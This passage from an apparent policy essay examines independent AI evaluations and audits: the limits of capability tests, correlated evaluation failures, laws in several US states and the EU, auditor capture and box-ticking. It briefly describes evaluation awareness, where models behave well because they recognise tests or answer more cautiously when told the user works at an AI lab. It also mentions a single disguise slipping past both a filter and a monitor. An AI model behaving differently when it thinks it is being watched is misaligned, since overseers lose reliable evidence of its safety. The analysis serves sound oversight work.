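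Evidence that a model lacks an ability is particularly hard to get. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Defences can also fail against a stronger attacker, as they did in AISI's Zero Energy tests, so a safety case needs to state when the developer will repeat its tests.

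Reviewers also have to examine the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes they should look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, leaving out results that contradict the conclusion, and assuming that attackers won't think of a simple trick. It also warns that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Someone therefore has to inspect the company itself to check the fourth claim in the table.

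More evidence helps only if its sources are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests, a safe model always passes, and reviewers start with even odds that the model is unsafe. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all three with probability 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. After three passes, the reviewers should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.8% too.

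Now suppose that all three tests use the same AI judge, and that there is a 10% chance that the judge can't recognise the relevant harm at all. If it can't, an unsafe model passes everything. If it can, let the model pass each test with probability 11.1%, which keeps the overall chance of passing any one test at 20%. The chance of passing all three is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111<sup>3</sup> ≈ 10.1%.

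After three passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%, more than ten times as high as before. Further tests with the same judge could not bring it below 9%. A few hours of checking the judge's decisions by hand could therefore be worth more than thousands more prompts.

Evaluation awareness can be a shared flaw of this kind, because a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them. Krywko reports that Transluce found a related effect in August 2026. Models tended to answer slightly more cautiously when researchers told them that the user worked at an AI laboratory. For that reason, a developer's red team and a well-known outside evaluator might both get misleadingly good results, while records of ordinary use would be less affected.

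Safeguards can share flaws too. If a filter misses one attack in ten and a separate monitor also misses one in ten, the two together miss one in 100, as long as their failures are unrelated. If the same disguise gets past both, they may still miss one in ten.

An audit also provides more independent evidence when the auditor chooses some of the tests, checks the judge or talks to staff who disagreed with the company's conclusion, rather than only rereading the company's results.

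### What the law requires

Several jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal duties. They differ most in what they require from outsiders.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No annual independent audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No annual independent audit |
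| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Qualified independent evaluators must test models |

The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure. New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. California also requires published frameworks. It protects whistleblowers and allows 15 days for incident reports.

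These duties would produce some of the public record that the Belfer researchers found missing, but only for incidents. A serious weakness found by an outside tester might not count as one if nobody has exploited it yet.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Charnock and colleagues note that the law also requires these developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

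But the Illinois audit checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. The auditor does not have to certify that a model is safe, and a company with a vague framework could comply easily. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold developers to account, so their content matters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

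Unlike Illinois, the EU code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the models themselves. Its weak point is access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. A developer could consider a few days with the public version of a model appropriate, while an evaluator might expect a month with a version without its safeguards.

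More rules of this kind are likely. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### Cost, capture and box-ticking

Realistic tests can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that to test a model responsibly, his team would need to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

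If only careful companies pay for audits, they may lose ground to careless competitors. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation, and suggest that government buyers should demand audits and that insurers could use the results to set prices. They also hope automation will reduce costs. Expense is a weak argument against auditing companies whose products reach hundreds of millions of people, but it does support starting with the developers whose models could do the most damage, as Illinois has done by limiting its audits to large developers.

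Auditors may also become too sympathetic to the company. The company would pay them in most of the proposed arrangements, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators who work in the company's offices also face social pressure. Chiodo describes auditors who enjoy staff drinks on Friday night and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

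The proposed remedies include publishing all financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues also call for an official "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. These measures would reduce financial pressure on auditors more than pressure from friendships. Outsiders who never work inside the company, such as GAO's investigators, remain useful because they face neither kind of pressure.

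A related dispute is over what companies may redact from evaluators' reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants his company to be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo and Edwards doubt that this distinction will hold. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions.

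An audit can also turn into box-ticking, where the company produces the right documents but nobody asks whether they describe a safe system. The Illinois law has some of this risk, because its audits check compliance. Brundage and colleagues recognise it and would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit if they find something unexpected. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds that audits work only if the underlying tests are rigorous and the results influence decisions. One sign of box-ticking would be a company that passes every year and never changes anything as a result.

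The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* raises a more basic objection, that evaluation organisations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders have to demonstrate a danger before anyone will delay a release, a company benefits whenever they lack the time, access or skill to find it. This criticism applies to much current testing, in which the developer can release a model unless somebody finds a serious problem. It applies less when the company must first present a convincing safety case, because gaps in the evidence would then count against release.
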